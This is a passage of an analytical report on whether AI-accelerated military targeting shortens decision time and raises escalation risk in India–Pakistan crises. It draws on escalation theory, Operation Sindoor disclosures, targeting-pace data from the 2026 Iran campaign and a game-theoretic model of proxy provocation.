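# AI-accelerated targeting and escalation in sub-conventional crises between nuclear rivals

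## Nuclear rivals, proxies and the argument about speed

India and Pakistan became rivals in 1947, when British rule ended and the subcontinent split into two states. By 1971 they had fought three wars, the first two over Kashmir, which both claim. Each tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and strategists have since called them a nuclear dyad, meaning a pair of rivals that both have the bomb. They have not fought a full-scale war since then, but they have fought on a smaller scale. In *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, the retired Indian diplomat Rakesh Sood (2026) counts a conflict at Kargil in 1999, then militarised crises in 2001–02, 2008, 2016, 2019 and 2025. Each of those five crises began with a militant attack in India or Indian-held Kashmir.

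Armed forces have begun to use artificial intelligence to find targets and plan strikes faster. Officers and scholars disagree about whether that speed makes a crisis between nuclear rivals more dangerous or less. The debate relies on a few terms and two older theories of why nuclear states fight small wars.

### The vocabulary

Sub-conventional conflict is violence below open war between armies, such as militant attacks, sabotage and covert raids. One example is the killing of 26 civilians at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir, in April 2025. A proxy is an armed group that a state supports against its rival, or that the rival accuses it of supporting. India regards Lashkar-e-Taiba, the group behind the 2008 Mumbai attacks, as a proxy of Pakistan, but Pakistan denies this.

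The nuclear threshold is the point in a conflict at which a state would use a nuclear weapon. For Pakistan that might be an Indian armoured column closing on Lahore, though nobody outside its leadership knows. Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis gains by striking first or escalating. Two states come close to it if their missiles are well hidden rather than parked in the open, because each can still retaliate after an attack.

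A conflict escalates when it grows in intensity or scope past a line that at least one side takes seriously. In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI separate three ways in which this happens:

- **Deliberate escalation** is intended. A government that has bombed militant camps goes on to bomb air bases, to force its rival to stop.
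- **Inadvertent escalation** follows from an intended act that the rival reads as worse than the attacker meant. Jets hit an air base to ground the fighters there, and the owner, who also keeps nuclear-capable aircraft on it, concludes that an attack on its nuclear forces has begun.
- **Accidental escalation** follows from an act nobody ordered, such as a missile that a crew launches by mistake during an inspection.

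### Why nuclear states fight small wars

In 1965 the American political scientist Glenn Snyder set out an idea already circulating among strategists, that the more stable the nuclear balance is, the less stable peace becomes at lower levels of violence. If neither side dares to start a nuclear war, smaller attacks may look safer because nobody expects them to escalate that far. The British military writer B.H. Liddell Hart had made much the same point about the hydrogen bomb in 1954. Later writers named the idea the stability–instability paradox and credited it to Snyder, but usually left out half of what he wrote. Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center in Washington, reread the original essay for Arms Control Wonk's *The Stability-Instability Paradox* (2010) and found that Snyder had gone on to say "one could argue precisely the opposite."

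Kapur (2005), in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace*, argued the opposite for South Asia. He first defines "stability" in the paradox as a low likelihood, in the leaders' own estimate, that a conventional war turns nuclear. In Cold War Europe, a low likelihood helped the Soviet Union, which had the stronger conventional army. If the United States would not risk its own cities for France or Germany, Soviet divisions could move west without much fear of nuclear retaliation. The United States therefore set out to make nuclear war more likely in the event of an attack. It stationed troops and short-range nuclear weapons in Europe so that any invasion would involve American forces from the first day.

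Kapur's objection rests on a difference in South Asia, where the weaker state is the one that wants to change the map. If nuclear escalation were improbable, Pakistan's weapons would give it little protection against India's larger army, so Pakistan ought to be cautious and India ought to hit back hard. Up to 2005, Kapur saw the reverse. Pakistani forces or their proxies repeatedly crossed into Indian-held territory, and India declined to strike back across the border. He concluded that the danger of escalation encouraged Pakistan. A limited attack is unlikely to bring an immediate nuclear reply, but it could grow into a full-scale conventional war, which could well turn nuclear. India holds back for fear of that sequence, and foreign governments hurry to mediate, which may win Pakistan a better settlement over Kashmir than it could get alone. Kapur sees an upper limit to this effect, because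 nobody would launch even a small raid if it were likely to trigger nuclear use immediately.

Half of Kapur's evidence has since changed, because India now strikes back. According to Sood, it raised the intensity and scope of its response in each of the three crises from 2016 to 2025. Indian leaders may think escalation is less likely than they once did, which would bring South Asia closer to Snyder's version, or they may accept more risk. Krepon lists Kenneth Waltz, Šumit Ganguly and Devin Hagerty among the more hopeful scholars, who took comfort that none of the early crises grew into a full war, but he did not share their optimism.

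The choice of theory matters for any technology that changes the odds of escalation. If Snyder's first sentence is right, a tool that makes strikes look controllable will lead to more strikes. On Kapur's account, a tool that makes escalation look more likely gives the weaker side better cover for provocation, at least up to his limit.

### The two nuclear doctrines

The two arsenals are similar in size, with roughly 160 to 180 warheads each according to the 2024 estimates that Sood uses, but the rules for using them differ greatly.

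India has pledged since 2003 not to use nuclear weapons first, except in response to a chemical or biological attack. It does not distinguish between battlefield weapons and larger ones, so a small Pakistani warhead fired at an Indian tank column would still count as nuclear use. The pledge constrains India fairly little, because it expects its conventional forces to deal with most threats. India also typically stores its warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. SIPRI notes that this makes a launch slower and reduces the risk of a hasty one.

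Pakistan has made no such pledge. Its policy of "full spectrum deterrence" assigns nuclear weapons a role at the strategic, operational and tactical levels, against conventional threats as well as nuclear ones. Its ballistic missiles range from the Nasr, which can reach 70 kilometres, to the Shaheen III, which can reach 2,750. It also deliberately keeps its threshold for nuclear use vague, which gives Indian commanders a reason to stop well short of any advance that might provoke a nuclear response.

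Sood gives an Indian reading, in which Pakistan uses its nuclear weapons as a shield for attacks on India. Khan, Mir and Abbas (2026) give a Pakistani one in *Marka-e-Haq*, a study from the Center for International Strategic Studies (CISS). They describe two decades of Indian attempts to make limited war possible without crossing Pakistan's nuclear threshold, from the "Cold Start" doctrine of the early 2000s to the air strike at Balakot in 2019. They add that India's newer "Dynamic Response Strategy" aims to shorten the time Pakistan has to decide. On either account, much depends on guesses made during a crisis, by Indian leaders about where the threshold lies and by Pakistani leaders about how far an attack will go.

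### The case that speed destabilises

Those guesses take time, and the commonest argument against military AI is that it will take the time away. The argument has three premises:

1. AI shortens the targeting cycle, meaning the steps from detecting a target to striking it and checking the result.
2. A shorter targeting cycle leaves leaders less time for the political decision cycle, in which they assign blame, weigh options and authorise force.
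3. Less time makes escalation likelier.

The first premise is about what armed forces want from AI. The Pentagon confirmed that its forces used AI tools to make targeting decisions faster in their 2026 campaign against Iran, according to The Next Web's *AI eclipsed nuclear weapons as the dominant threat*.

Fear connects the first premise to the second. If one side can find and hit targets within minutes, the other may worry that its aircraft and launchers will be destroyed before its cabinet has met, and its commanders will press for an early response. Horowitz (2026) extends this reasoning in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, suggesting that a state that expects to lose a conventional war very fast might plan to launch nuclear weapons on warning of an attack, or authorize field commanders in advance to use them.

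The third premise, from psychology, is that people who must decide quickly fall back on mental shortcuts and make worse decisions. For this reason, *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to the 2026 journal roundtable in which Horowitz's essay appeared, treats compressed timelines as harmful to stability in themselves.

The argument needs all three premises. The first premise could be true and the second false if software cut the search for a target from days to minutes but a cabinet still took two weeks to decide.

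SIPRI also takes this view, but words it carefully. Chernavskikh and Palayer write that AI outside the nuclear forces "may compress decision-making timelines" and so raise the risk of miscalculation, and they call the subject relatively underexplored. They also point out that India and Pakistan are neighbours. Missiles fired between them have short flight times, which leave little time to decide even without AI.

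Pakistani officials put it more strongly. In May 2026, at the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual defence forum in Singapore, Lieutenant General Nauman Zakria, who heads Pakistan's Army Rocket Force Command, spoke of the collapse of the "OODA loop", the military's term for the sequence observe, orient, decide, act. Bloomberg's *At summit, AI dangers dwarf nuclear concerns* (2026) quotes him as saying, "People will act irrationally, and the actions will be extreme." His full speech was milder. In the version in Dawn's *Pakistan's 'resolute response' in May 2025 conflict debunked notion of space* (2026), he said that technology is "not inherently destabilising" and that the difficulty lies in how states govern and use it. On 24 November 2026 Pakistan's ambassador to the United Nations, Syed Haider Shah, told the Security Council that AI in military operations leaves less time for human judgement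 in a crisis and raises the risk of "unintended escalation", according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan warns nuclear weapons must remain under 'human control'* (2026). They may well be right, but Pakistan also has a reason to stress the danger if Kapur and Sood are correct that fear of escalation restrains India and draws in outside mediators.

The fullest record of this opinion is the CISS survey. Khan and colleagues questioned 59 specialists based in Pakistan: 26 in nuclear strategy, 16 in diplomacy and policy, 10 in emerging technologies and 7 in conventional military affairs. More than 83 per cent called emerging technologies moderately or strongly destabilising, and about 8 per cent called them stabilising. The respondents could then pick several mechanisms by which technology affects escalation:

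| Mechanism | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Escalation ambiguity (difficulty in reading what an act means) | 64% |
| Reduced decision time | 59% |
| Better targeting and surveillance | 44% |
| Risks from autonomous systems | 27% |
| Cyber vulnerabilities | 22% |

Khan and colleagues name reduced decision time as the primary driver of escalation among the five. Their evidence is that 31 per cent of the people who picked it (11 of 35) saw a high probability of a major India–Pakistan crisis within one to two years, against 17 per cent of those who did not (4 of 24). Chance could easily produce that gap in groups so small. The question also concerned the likelihood of a crisis, not escalation once a crisis has begun.

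The survey has other limits, several of which the researchers acknowledge. They chose respondents for their expertise and do not claim that the group is representative. None of the respondents was based in India. The questions grouped AI with cyber operations, surveillance and drones, so none of the percentages is about AI alone. All 59 respondents agreed that populism in India raises the risk of escalation, which suggests that they think alike. The survey is good evidence of what Pakistan's strategic community believes. Those beliefs matter too, since people who expect to have little time may plan accordingly.

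### The case that speed helps

*Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes two ways new technology could help stabilise a crisis. The first is by improving information. Leaders in a crisis often do not know who attacked, with what, or whether more is coming. Software that sorts intelligence quickly could help them pick out real signals and avoid misreading a rival, and satellite surveillance could give them longer to watch events develop. The second is through precision, because a government that can destroy one building from a great distance has an option between doing nothing and sending in an army. However, the contributors to the roundtable are collectively pessimistic about the short to medium term.

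The last part of the argument is that losing an uncrewed aircraft should create less public demand for revenge, because there is no pilot for the enemy to kill or capture. Even Khan and colleagues, who see technology as a danger overall, grant that it reduces casualties in a confrontation. On this view, information, small strikes and low casualties all make it easier for a leader to do less or to stop.

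Faster detection could rush leaders into a decision, but it could also give them more time to make one. Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and a Pentagon official from 2022 to 2024, gives the example of early warning, where an algorithm that recognises a missile launch sooner leaves the people who must respond more time to think. He also doubts that armed forces will adopt AI as recklessly as the pessimists assume, because they want weapons that work and leaders want to keep control over escalation.

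Horowitz himself argues that the effect of AI depends first on whether people trust it as much as it deserves. They tend to trust a new technology too much, and he sees the greatest danger at this stage, from automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without enough checking. Later, often after accidents, they may trust it too little and ignore sound warnings. Trust and performance converge with experience. The effect also depends on how sure a state is of its second-strike capability, meaning its ability to hit back after a nuclear attack. A state that feels secure has little reason to gamble on unproven automation, but one that feels exposed has more, and Horowitz names North Korea "or even Pakistan" as states that might be tempted. He is writing chiefly about AI in nuclear forces, where he finds too little evidence for even a weak empirical claim, so his conditions apply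 to strikes on militants only by analogy.

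## What a decision cycle is and which parts AI shortens

People who worry that AI will shorten the "decision cycle" in a crisis may mean any of three periods. Officers and gunners control the first, cabinets control the second, and the third depends on how one side responds to the other.

### Three clocks

The targeting cycle runs from detecting a target to checking the results of the strike. The political decision cycle runs from assigning blame to authorising force. The exchange interval is the time between one side's strike and the other side's reply, including the replying side's political decision and any accompanying military preparation.

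The India-Pakistan crisis of May 2025 included all three intervals. *Algorithmic Sovereignty in South Asia* (Sareen 2025) dates the Pahalgam attack to 22 April and the start of India's missile strikes to 6 May. Those two weeks were India's political decision cycle. The exchange interval started when the missiles landed, and Pakistan determined its length. The targeting cycle was the time Indian gunners then needed to find and hit a single target, such as a Pakistani gun near the Line of Control, the military line that divides Kashmir.

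Suppose, for illustration, that a cabinet needs fourteen days to decide on a strike and its armed forces need three days to prepare it. If preparation starts only after the decision, the missiles launch on day 17, and software that cuts preparation to an hour moves the launch to day 14. If the staff prepare while the cabinet deliberates, the missiles launch on day 14 with or without the software. Once fighting has begun, a cabinet that has already authorised retaliation may approve the next strike in two hours, and three days of preparation then make up nearly all of the wait. AI should therefore shorten the wait least in the days after a militant attack and most in the middle of an exchange of fire.

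### Boyd's loop

The OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) comes from John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who became a theorist of war. He described combat as a contest between two people who each repeat those four steps. In the popular version, the faster one wins because the slower one is always reacting to a situation that has already changed. In June 2025, Air Marshal Ashutosh Dixit, then chief of India's Integrated Defence Staff, said that victory in future wars will go to whoever completes the loop "the fastest", according to South Asian Voices, an online magazine of the Stimson Center.

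Slightly East of New's *The OODA Loop and Lean* traces Boyd's idea from a plain circle of four words, much like the improvement cycles that factories use, to a more complicated diagram he drew in June 1995. Orientation, at the centre of that diagram, stands for how people make sense of what they see. Their heritage and culture shape how they do this.

In a crisis between India and Pakistan, most of the danger lies in orientation. An Indian cabinet has to judge whether Pakistan's army ordered a massacre or merely failed to prevent it, and a Pakistani general has to judge what a missile that hit an air base was meant to destroy. Faster observation helps with either judgement only if the missing information is something a sensor can detect. Applying a lesson from air combat to a nuclear crisis is also a problem because a fighter pilot wants to confuse the opponent, whereas a government trying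 to keep a war limited needs its rival to understand what is going on.

### From finding a target to checking the result

The military targeting sequence, also called the "kill chain", is narrower and more mechanical than Boyd's loop. Its six steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. This wording grew out of a 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then head of the US Air Force, who predicted that it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target" anything moving on the surface of the Earth. "Engage" and "assess" came later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000).

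*C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, a page from the military handbook publisher The Lightning Press, ties the six steps to dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that appear during the fighting. Minutes matter with such targets, for example a missile launcher that has just left its shelter. American doctrine treats deliberate targeting separately. Planners choose those targets, often buildings, well ahead, and minutes seldom matter.

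The fullest public description of AI in this sequence covers the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software, which the data company Palantir builds. Maven is a decision-support system, which means it combines intelligence and proposes targets or options for people to approve. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, draws on Pentagon demonstrations, interviews and unpublished Palantir documents.

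Finding a target means spotting something that deserves a closer look, which is difficult because there is so much footage. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its imagery. Object-recognition software searches the footage first and draws a yellow box around anything that resembles a target. Other programs detect changes over time. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional scenario by the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, describes algorithms flagging twelve sites in a month, including a disused community centre that unmarked trucks keep visiting. People choose which area to watch, and they accept or reject the labels.

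Fixing a target means establishing what it is and exactly where it is. Combining data from different sensors helps most at this step, because a radar echo, a radio signal and a drone picture may all come from the same vehicle. The version of Maven at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Analysts used to consult separate systems and sometimes paper printouts. Drew Cukor, the project's founding director, said they spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. An analyst still has to confirm that the object is a missile launcher and not a fuel truck.

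Tracking means following a target until a weapon reaches it. If a vehicle drives under trees or switches off its radio, software can estimate its position from its past movements. Someone then has to decide whether that estimate is accurate enough for a strike or whether to send a drone for another look.

The "target" step is the choice of what to hit and with what. Maven lists the aircraft and missiles within reach and ranks them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that people once moved each detection by hand through eight or nine systems between identifying a target and acting on it. Commanders and their lawyers still judge whether the target is lawful, how many civilians are near it and whether it is worth the risk. The political decision cycle also affects this step, because leaders decide which kinds of target a commander may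 hit without asking them first.

A person orders the strike, in Maven's case from the same screen, and after that, the speed of the strike depends mostly on the weapon. The Indian army, for example, wants a loitering munition, an uncrewed weapon that circles an area, searches for a target and dives into it. The Week's *Indian Army on the hunt for its next big AI-powered weapon* (2026) gives the requirements as a range of 1,000 kilometres, a speed of at least 400 kilometres an hour and AI-enabled targeting that works without satellite navigation. At that minimum speed, the weapon would take two and a half hours to fly 1,000 kilometres, however quickly a computer had picked the target.

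Assessment closes the cycle. Drones and satellites look at the site again, and people judge whether the strike worked and whether to repeat it.

Estimates of the total saving vary in quality. The firmest comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps in 2023 and 2024. With Maven, about 20 people matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 staff. That is a large saving of labour, but it does not show that any single target was processed faster. In an interview for a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, an unnamed official at the Pentagon's mapping agency claimed that image recognition had increased speed tenfold and language models a further fivefold. CSIS also holds that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", though most of its evidence is about output rather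 than the quality of judgement.

### What India has disclosed

India's account comes mainly from a press briefing in New Delhi on 6 October 2025 by Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who ran the army's information systems during Operation Sindoor, India's name for its campaign that May. He said that AI had shortened the kill chain and that there was a "human in the loop", according to ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India's first AI-enabled operation*. Press reports of the briefing include no figures for how long the kill chain took with or without the software.

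The army combined about 23 applications. The most directly relevant to targeting is the Electronic Intelligence Collation and Analysis System (ECAS), which analyses signals from radars and radios. Each type of equipment has a characteristic frequency and signature, and Indian agencies had recorded those of Pakistani equipment for 26 years, along with each piece's movements and unit. The army trained a model on that archive and added live feeds from drones, radars and satellites to estimate where a given piece of equipment would be. News Arena's *Domestic AI platforms used during Operation Sindoor* (2025) describes ECAS as a tool that "will identify and prioritise" threats, and separately lists an electronic intelligence application that the army modified during the fighting to locate Pakistani sensors. It is therefore unclear how much of ECAS was working in May.

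Trinetra is used after detection. It combines operations and intelligence into one picture, so that a local commander and a headquarters see the same thing. The army connected it to Project Sanjay, a surveillance system that takes in reports from ground and air sensors, checks them, removes duplicates and passes the result up to army headquarters. Majumdar reports in *India unveils new surveillance system*, for the defence publisher Janes, that Sanjay uses AI to identify and locate targets, and that the government means it for "conventional and sub-conventional operations". The defence minister launched Sanjay in January 2025, and the army was due to start receiving it in March, in three phases, according to GKnow's *Defence Minister flags off Battlefield Surveillance System SANJAY*. Few units can have had it by May.

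Other programs summarised events from the previous three hours and drew heat maps that helped a joint control centre decide where to send resources. A weather application forecast the wind up to 200 kilometres inside Pakistan, which gunners need to know to fire accurately at long range.

Sahni's best-known claim, reported in The Tribune's *AI enables 94 per cent accuracy in targeting enemy assets*, is that the archive and the live feeds together achieved 94 per cent accuracy. He says they also let the army pinpoint "where a particular machine, such as a gun or missile unit", would be along the border. Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025) quotes him as saying "over 90 per cent" at the same briefing.

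None of the reports defines "accuracy". If a sector holds 100 Pakistani guns and the software names 50 positions, 47 of them correctly, then 94 per cent of its answers are right, but it has missed more than half the guns. If it finds 94 of the guns but also marks 200 empty fields, someone could still call that 94 per cent accuracy. The figure also depends on how close to the gun an estimate had to be to count as correct, how old it could be, and whether the army checked it in combat or against old records. Even on the most generous reading, some strikes would hit the wrong place.

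The claim also concerns soldiers' equipment, not militants. According to a 2026 article in South Asian Voices, the archive covered the radio emissions, equipment locations and movements of Pakistani army units. An artillery regiment uses the same radios for years, belongs to a known unit and moves in ways that an archive can capture. A militant cell may have nothing more distinctive than mobile phones and a rented house. Sareen lists the nine sites that India struck first as militant infrastructure, including training camps, arms depots and communication hubs. A record of Pakistani army emissions would be little help in identifying who was inside them, and even less in identifying who had ordered the killings at Pahalgam. Sareen, who relies heavily on Indian press and official accounts, also credits India's AI with helping to avoid uncontrolled escalation, but the 94 per cent figure cannot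 support that conclusion.

India has automated more of the work in air defence. Its Akashteer system gathers data from many radars and, according to the Press Information Bureau, allows "automated, real-time engagement decisions" against aircraft, drones and missiles. Defenders must act quickly because an incoming missile may leave them only a minute or two. Shooting one down is also a much smaller political step than striking across the border.

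### What Pakistan has disclosed

Pakistan has published less. Its air force set up a Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Computing in 2020, according to the South Asian Voices article that quotes Dixit, or in 2022, according to the magazine's 2026 article. The centre works on recognising threats automatically, combining data, and adapting electronic warfare to the enemy's signals. Sareen found no conclusive evidence that Pakistan used AI widely in combat in May 2025.

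In February 2026 Pakistan's air force held an exercise called Golden Eagle (Gold Eagle in some reports). According to the official description in Radio Pakistan's *PAF conducts Exercise Golden Eagle in Southern Command* (2026), two opposing forces practised "AI-enabled, net-centric operations", crewed aircraft worked alongside attack drones and loitering munitions, and a new command centre in Islamabad directed the exercise. The description does not explain what the AI did or how long any step took. Arab News' *Pakistan air chief highlights modernization as PAF marks seven years* reports that the head of the air force, Air Chief Marshal Zaheer Ahmed Baber Sidhu, spoke that month of a "home-grown multi-domain kill chain". He has also credited the kill chain with Pakistan's successes in May 2025. His claim is about linking sensors to weapons quickly, much of which an air force can do with data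 links and without AI.

Both countries want more of this technology. On 27 October 2026 the Indian company Sarvam announced an agreement with the Integrated Defence Staff to build AI for all three services. *Defence Ministry arm, Sarvam sign pact for tri-service AI projects* (IANS, 2026) lists decision support, target acquisition and combining data "across the sensor-to-shooter loop" among the defence ministry's priorities for military AI, with people keeping oversight of operational decisions. Sahni had also promised a military language model within six months of his briefing. Pakistan's naval chief, Admiral Naveed Ashraf, said in November 2026 that AI was reshaping modern warfare, according to Gilani's *AI, Information Technology Reshaping Modern Warfare* (2026).

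### The Iran war as a measure of speed

Because there are so few timings from South Asia, writers on the region often turn to the American campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The 2026 South Asian Voices article notes that US forces struck 2,000 targets in four days, while the earlier campaign against Islamic State reportedly took about six months to strike as many. The article calls this a 45-fold increase in tempo, which is just 180 days divided by four.

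The comparison seems to come from Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026), where the numbers are different. Airwars set about 4,000 targets, hit by the United States and Israel together, against just over 3,000 in the first six months of the war on Islamic State. At that earlier pace of about 17 a day, 2,000 targets would have taken four months, so the American increase was closer to 30-fold. Airwars also collected figures for other campaigns, and they are more useful than the single comparison:

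| Campaign | Targets declared | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Israel in Iran, 2026 | about 4,000 | first 4 days | 1,000 |
| US share of the above | over 2,000 | first 4 days | 500 |
| Israel in Gaza, 2023 | 11,000 | first 23 days | 478 |
| Israel in Iran, 2025 | 900 | 12 days | 75 |
| US in Yemen, 2025 | over 1,000 | 52 days | just under 20 |
| US-led coalition against Islamic State, from 2014 | just over 3,000 | first 6 months | 17 |

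Airwars warns that armed forces count targets in different ways, so small differences in the table mean little. Even so, the Yemen campaign is evidence against the idea that software sets the pace of strikes. Central Command had been using Maven since at least 2024, yet it hit targets in Yemen at almost the same daily rate as the coalition fighting Islamic State a decade earlier. Maven grew between the Yemen and Iran campaigns, from about 20,000 users to perhaps 80,000 by CSIS's estimate. But Iran is a large state with air defences, missile factories and command posts, and the United States sent a far bigger force against it.

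The Iran campaign suggests other limits. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours by working through a list that Central Command had kept for years, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. The pace then eased, probably because long-range missiles, which cost about $3.5 million each, were scarce. It rose again once Iran's air defences had been destroyed and aircraft could fly in with bombs costing under $100,000. After the tenth day it settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, since aircraft needed maintenance, crews needed rest, and planners, who had probably used up the original list, needed time to identify and validate new targets.

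Maven may have helped a great deal with those new targets. Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on it to identify the most important ones and help choose weapons (Arms Control Association, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Classified use of the system rose by 89 per cent in a month, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense (*'Insatiable appetite' for AI*). But the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how it performed (Al-Monitor, 2026), so outsiders cannot separate its contribution from that of the extra aircraft.

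The fear in South Asia is about how quickly a force could hit one launcher or one air base after detecting it. A daily target total is also the wrong measure for such a crisis, because a force can raise it by adding planners and aircraft without getting faster at any single target. India opened its May 2025 campaign with nine sites, few enough that a staff could have prepared them by hand in the two weeks available.

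### Striking sooner and having to decide sooner

The South Asian Voices article that quotes Dixit describes an older pattern in which states detect an attack, verify who did it, deliberate and then act. It argues that AI-enabled systems "bypass these stages almost entirely". That would be true of a system authorized to strike across the border on its own, but neither country has described one, and India says that people keep the decision. The article also concedes that states have rarely followed the full sequence. Its example is India's alleged decision to strike after Pahalgam without confirming who the attackers were, which would have been a choice by ministers rather than an effect of AI.

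A faster targeting cycle can even give leaders planning a strike more time to think. If a cabinet wants its missiles to land on day 14, and preparation takes three days and cannot begin without approval, ministers must decide by day 11. If preparation takes an hour and the target is fixed, like a training camp, they can wait until day 14 and use the extra days to check the intelligence or let a foreign government mediate.

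India's software is meant to find guns and missile units, and a mobile launcher may not stay in place for long. If it will be in the open for twenty minutes, a commander who has to telephone Delhi for permission will probably lose the target. The army then has a reason to ask for permission in advance, and a government that agrees has decided before knowing the circumstances.

The country that expects to be hit is under more pressure to decide quickly than the country planning the strike. Because India could strike sooner, Pakistani commanders may want to move or fire their launchers early, even if Indian ministers intend to take two weeks. The strength of that pressure depends on what Pakistan thinks the Indian software can do, and its commanders may plan around a figure of 94 per cent whether or not it is correct.

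## Striking a proxy and blaming its sponsor

On the night of 6–7 May 2025, India attacked nine sites that it linked to militant groups. It says it killed more than 100 terrorists. Political scientist Christopher Clary (*Four Days in May*, Stimson Center, 2025) doubts that many militants were there. Pakistan had two weeks' warning, and press reports described its authorities clearing people out of likely targets. Clary reads the strikes mainly as a signal to Pakistan's government. Two of the sites were in Muridke and Bahawalpur, cities in Punjab, the country's heartland. Their links to the anti-India groups Lashkar-e-Taiba and Jaish-e-Muhammad had been public for decades, but most observers thought India would never dare to hit them. By hitting them, India warned Pakistan that an attack in Kashmir could bring retaliation anywhere in the country. It left Pakistan's armed forces alone in that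 first round to show that the warning had limits.

A faster strike would have sent a harsher message. If the missiles had landed on 24 April, before anyone had cleared the buildings, they would probably have killed many more people, and Pakistan's leaders would have found it harder not to retaliate.

### Location, authorship and sponsorship

After a militant attack, a government considering retaliation needs to know where the militants are, who carried out the attack, and whether the state behind them ordered it, allowed it or failed to stop it. Officials often treat these as one question. The statement "Pakistan-based terrorists did this", for example, combines several findings that rest on different evidence.

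Suppose that, a week after a massacre, an Indian drone finds twelve armed men in a camp ten kilometres beyond the Line of Control. Software can spot the camp, count the men and follow them if they move, which gives a commander a target. The pictures don't show whether any of them took part in the massacre, or whether a Pakistani colonel knew about it beforehand.

AI can help somewhat in identifying the attackers, for example by comparing a face in a witness's video with a database or searching months of phone records for a number that was near the scene. It is least useful for establishing the sponsor's role. A program can transcribe and translate an order in seconds, but only if someone intercepted it, and a careful officer may have given it in a private room. If the sponsor merely failed to stop the attack, there may be almost no evidence to find, because it would consist of things that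 officials did not do.

### Why a sponsor may not be in control

A principal–agent problem arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, who has different aims and whom it cannot fully monitor. According to India, Pakistan's army gives militant groups money, training and shelter to put pressure on India over Kashmir. A group may also want to outdo a rival, wreck peace talks or start a war, and it usually knows more than its sponsor about what its men are planning.

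If the sponsor insisted on approving every attack, it would leave a trail of orders and lose much of its ability to deny involvement, which is one of the main reasons to use a proxy. Keeping its distance makes its involvement easier to deny but raises the risk of an attack it did not want.

The sponsor may be divided as well. After the 2008 Mumbai attack, Indian officials believed that Pakistan's civilian government had played no part in it and did not control the ISI, the military intelligence agency. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) uses the case to illustrate how a third party can set two governments against each other.

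A punitive strike may persuade an army that ordered or tolerated an attack to behave differently next time. But if the army tried to stop the attack and failed, the strike punishes the only people who could police the group responsible.

### How a provocation can start a fight

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, two leaders simultaneously choose between a hawkish action, such as mobilising troops or launching a strike, and a dovish one. Each leader has a cost of being hawkish, *c*, which only that leader knows. If only one leader is hawkish, that leader gains an advantage, *μ*, and the other suffers a loss, *d*.

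| | Rival is hawkish | Rival is dovish |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader is hawkish** | −*c* | *μ* − *c* |
| **Leader is dovish** | −*d* | 0 |

If a leader thinks the rival will be hawkish with probability *p*, the hawkish choice is better whenever *μ* − *c* + (*d* − *μ*)*p* is above zero. For illustration, suppose *μ* = 2 and *d* = 10. For a leader with a cost of 6, the expression becomes −4 + 8*p*, so that leader will fight if the chance that the rival fights is more than one half. Leaders with costs below 2 always fight, and those with costs above 10 never do. Leaders in between prefer peace if the rival is peaceful, but would rather fight if the rival does.

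Baliga and Sjöström then add an extremist in country A, who wants A's leader to fight and knows how willing that leader is. Events follow in four steps:

1. The extremist stages a public provocation only if A's leader is wavering, meaning that the leader would stay peaceful if left alone but would fight out of fear. A committed hawk needs no push. A committed dove would not respond to one, and the provocation would only make country B more hostile.
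2. B's leader understands this, and infers from the provocation that A's leader is about to turn hawkish.
3. B's leader therefore chooses to fight, unless B's leader is a committed dove.
4. A's leader expects that and fights too.

Each leader's fear of the other turns out to be correct, and both are worse off than if the extremist did not exist. In the basic version the provocation is only a message and does no damage, but the result also holds for acts that have a downside for the extremist, such as a massacre, as long as the downside is not too large.

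Baliga and Sjöström apply this to South Asia, with Pakistan as country A, India as country B and the ISI as the extremist. They call recent attacks by ISI-sponsored militants "(moderately) good news" about Pakistan's leaders, since nobody would need to provoke a crisis if those leaders were already determined to fight over Kashmir. After a massacre, however, Indian ministers are likely to conclude that Pakistan's leaders are determined to fight.

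The mechanism works only if toughness on one side makes the other side tougher. If *μ* is larger than *d*, each leader tends to back down when the rival looks aggressive, and the extremist cannot start a fight. Baliga and Sjöström accept that governments are often unsure which case they are in. The model may also not fit Pakistan, where the army has long dominated policy towards India. Many Indians would say that the ISI acts for the country's real leaders and is not a third party. If they are right, an attack is Pakistani policy and the model does not describe it.

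### What an automatic reply would change

The model does not include time as a variable, so speed matters by changing how likely a reply is and what the other side can do before the reply comes.

Baliga and Sjöström come close to modeling an automatic reply when they suppose that a leader who ignores a provocation will look weak and may lose office. They give B's leader an extra political reward for hitting back. With a reward of 5, the leader whose cost is 6 gets 1 + 8*p*, which is above zero even if *p* is zero, so that leader will retaliate even when certain that A wants peace. If the reward is larger than *d* − *μ* (8 in this example), then under some further mathematical conditions no outcome remains in which both leaders ignore the provocation.

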